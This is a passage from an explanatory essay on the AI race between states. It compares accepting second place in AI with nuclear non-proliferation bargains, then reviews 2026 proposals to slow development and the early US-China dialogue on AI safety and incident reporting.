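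Tan sees a further problem near the end of a race. If inspections show that no rival is close to AGI, a state can take its time. But if they show that a rival is about to succeed, the state behind may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose everything. So inspections would reduce the pressure to rush early in the race but make the last months more dangerous, unless the state behind could also count on doing well in second place.

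States that gave up nuclear weapons faced a similar choice. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The inspections have worked fairly well, but the nuclear powers have not disarmed. Most members have stayed in the treaty anyway, many of them under the protection of a nuclear ally.

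When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine handed them over in the 1990s in return for reactor fuel and a promise by the United States, Britain and Russia to respect its borders, but not to defend them. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government, a case that North Korean officials have often mentioned. South Africa, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons and have not been attacked, but they had fewer enemies. These cases suggest that such promises hold when nobody has a strong reason to break them.

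Second place in AI would be better than these bargains in one way, because China or Russia could accept it without giving up any warheads and so would not have to trust a written guarantee against invasion. They would most need to verify that the leader was not building sensors and interceptors that could defeat their forces, and satellites can detect some of that. But second place would be harder to reverse. A state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty can pick up roughly where it stopped, as North Korea did when it withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, whereas a state that stopped developing AI while its rival carried on would have less chance of catching up every month. A country without nuclear weapons that accepted second place would have no deterrent of its own and little hope of re-entering the race.

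For these reasons, a follower is more likely to accept limits that also bind the leader, and to insist on continuing its own research up to those limits.

### Where proposals to slow down stand

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic head Dario Amodei described AI models as tools of global and national strategic consequence. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to keep autocracies out. China would have little reason to accept second place on those terms, which offer it neither access nor a share. In July, employees of leading AI companies called for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, in a letter reported by Fortune. They wanted the tools built with other countries, partly to address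 the fear that a pause would give China the lead.

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could show a government how far its own companies had got, but a foreign rival would learn from them only if it was allowed to see their findings. Trump's view was that a smart president is all that is needed to rein in AI, according to a New York Times headline that Rendall and colleagues cite.

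The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described AI exchanges during trade consultations as candid and constructive. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed days later to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that they also agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

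On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command of the technology, and warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said they would go on competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

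Nothing on Bessent's list would limit how fast either side develops AI, share its benefits or guarantee access to it. A channel for communicating about incidents could still affect the race, because a state is less likely to retaliate if it knows that an incident was an accident and not an attack. Shared testing methods might make later limits easier to check. Washington and Moscow installed their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their strategic missiles until 1972. Bessent expected Trump and Xi to advance the AI dialogue in Shenzhen, around a summit on 18 and 19 November, and the Straits Times expected them to meet again in Miami in December.
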